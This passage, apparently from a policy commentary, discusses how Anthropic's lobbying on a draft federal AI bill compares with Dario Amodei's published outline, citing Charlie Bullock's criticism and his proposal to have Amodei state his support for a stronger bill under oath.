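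What a company's lobbyists support is also a better guide to its position than its public statements. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the October draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay he criticised the draft much more harshly, complaining that it was the only federal bill Anthropic had backed and that it contained none of the essay's main ideas. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. From January, any Democratic committee chair could do so and invite Amodei to answer under oath.
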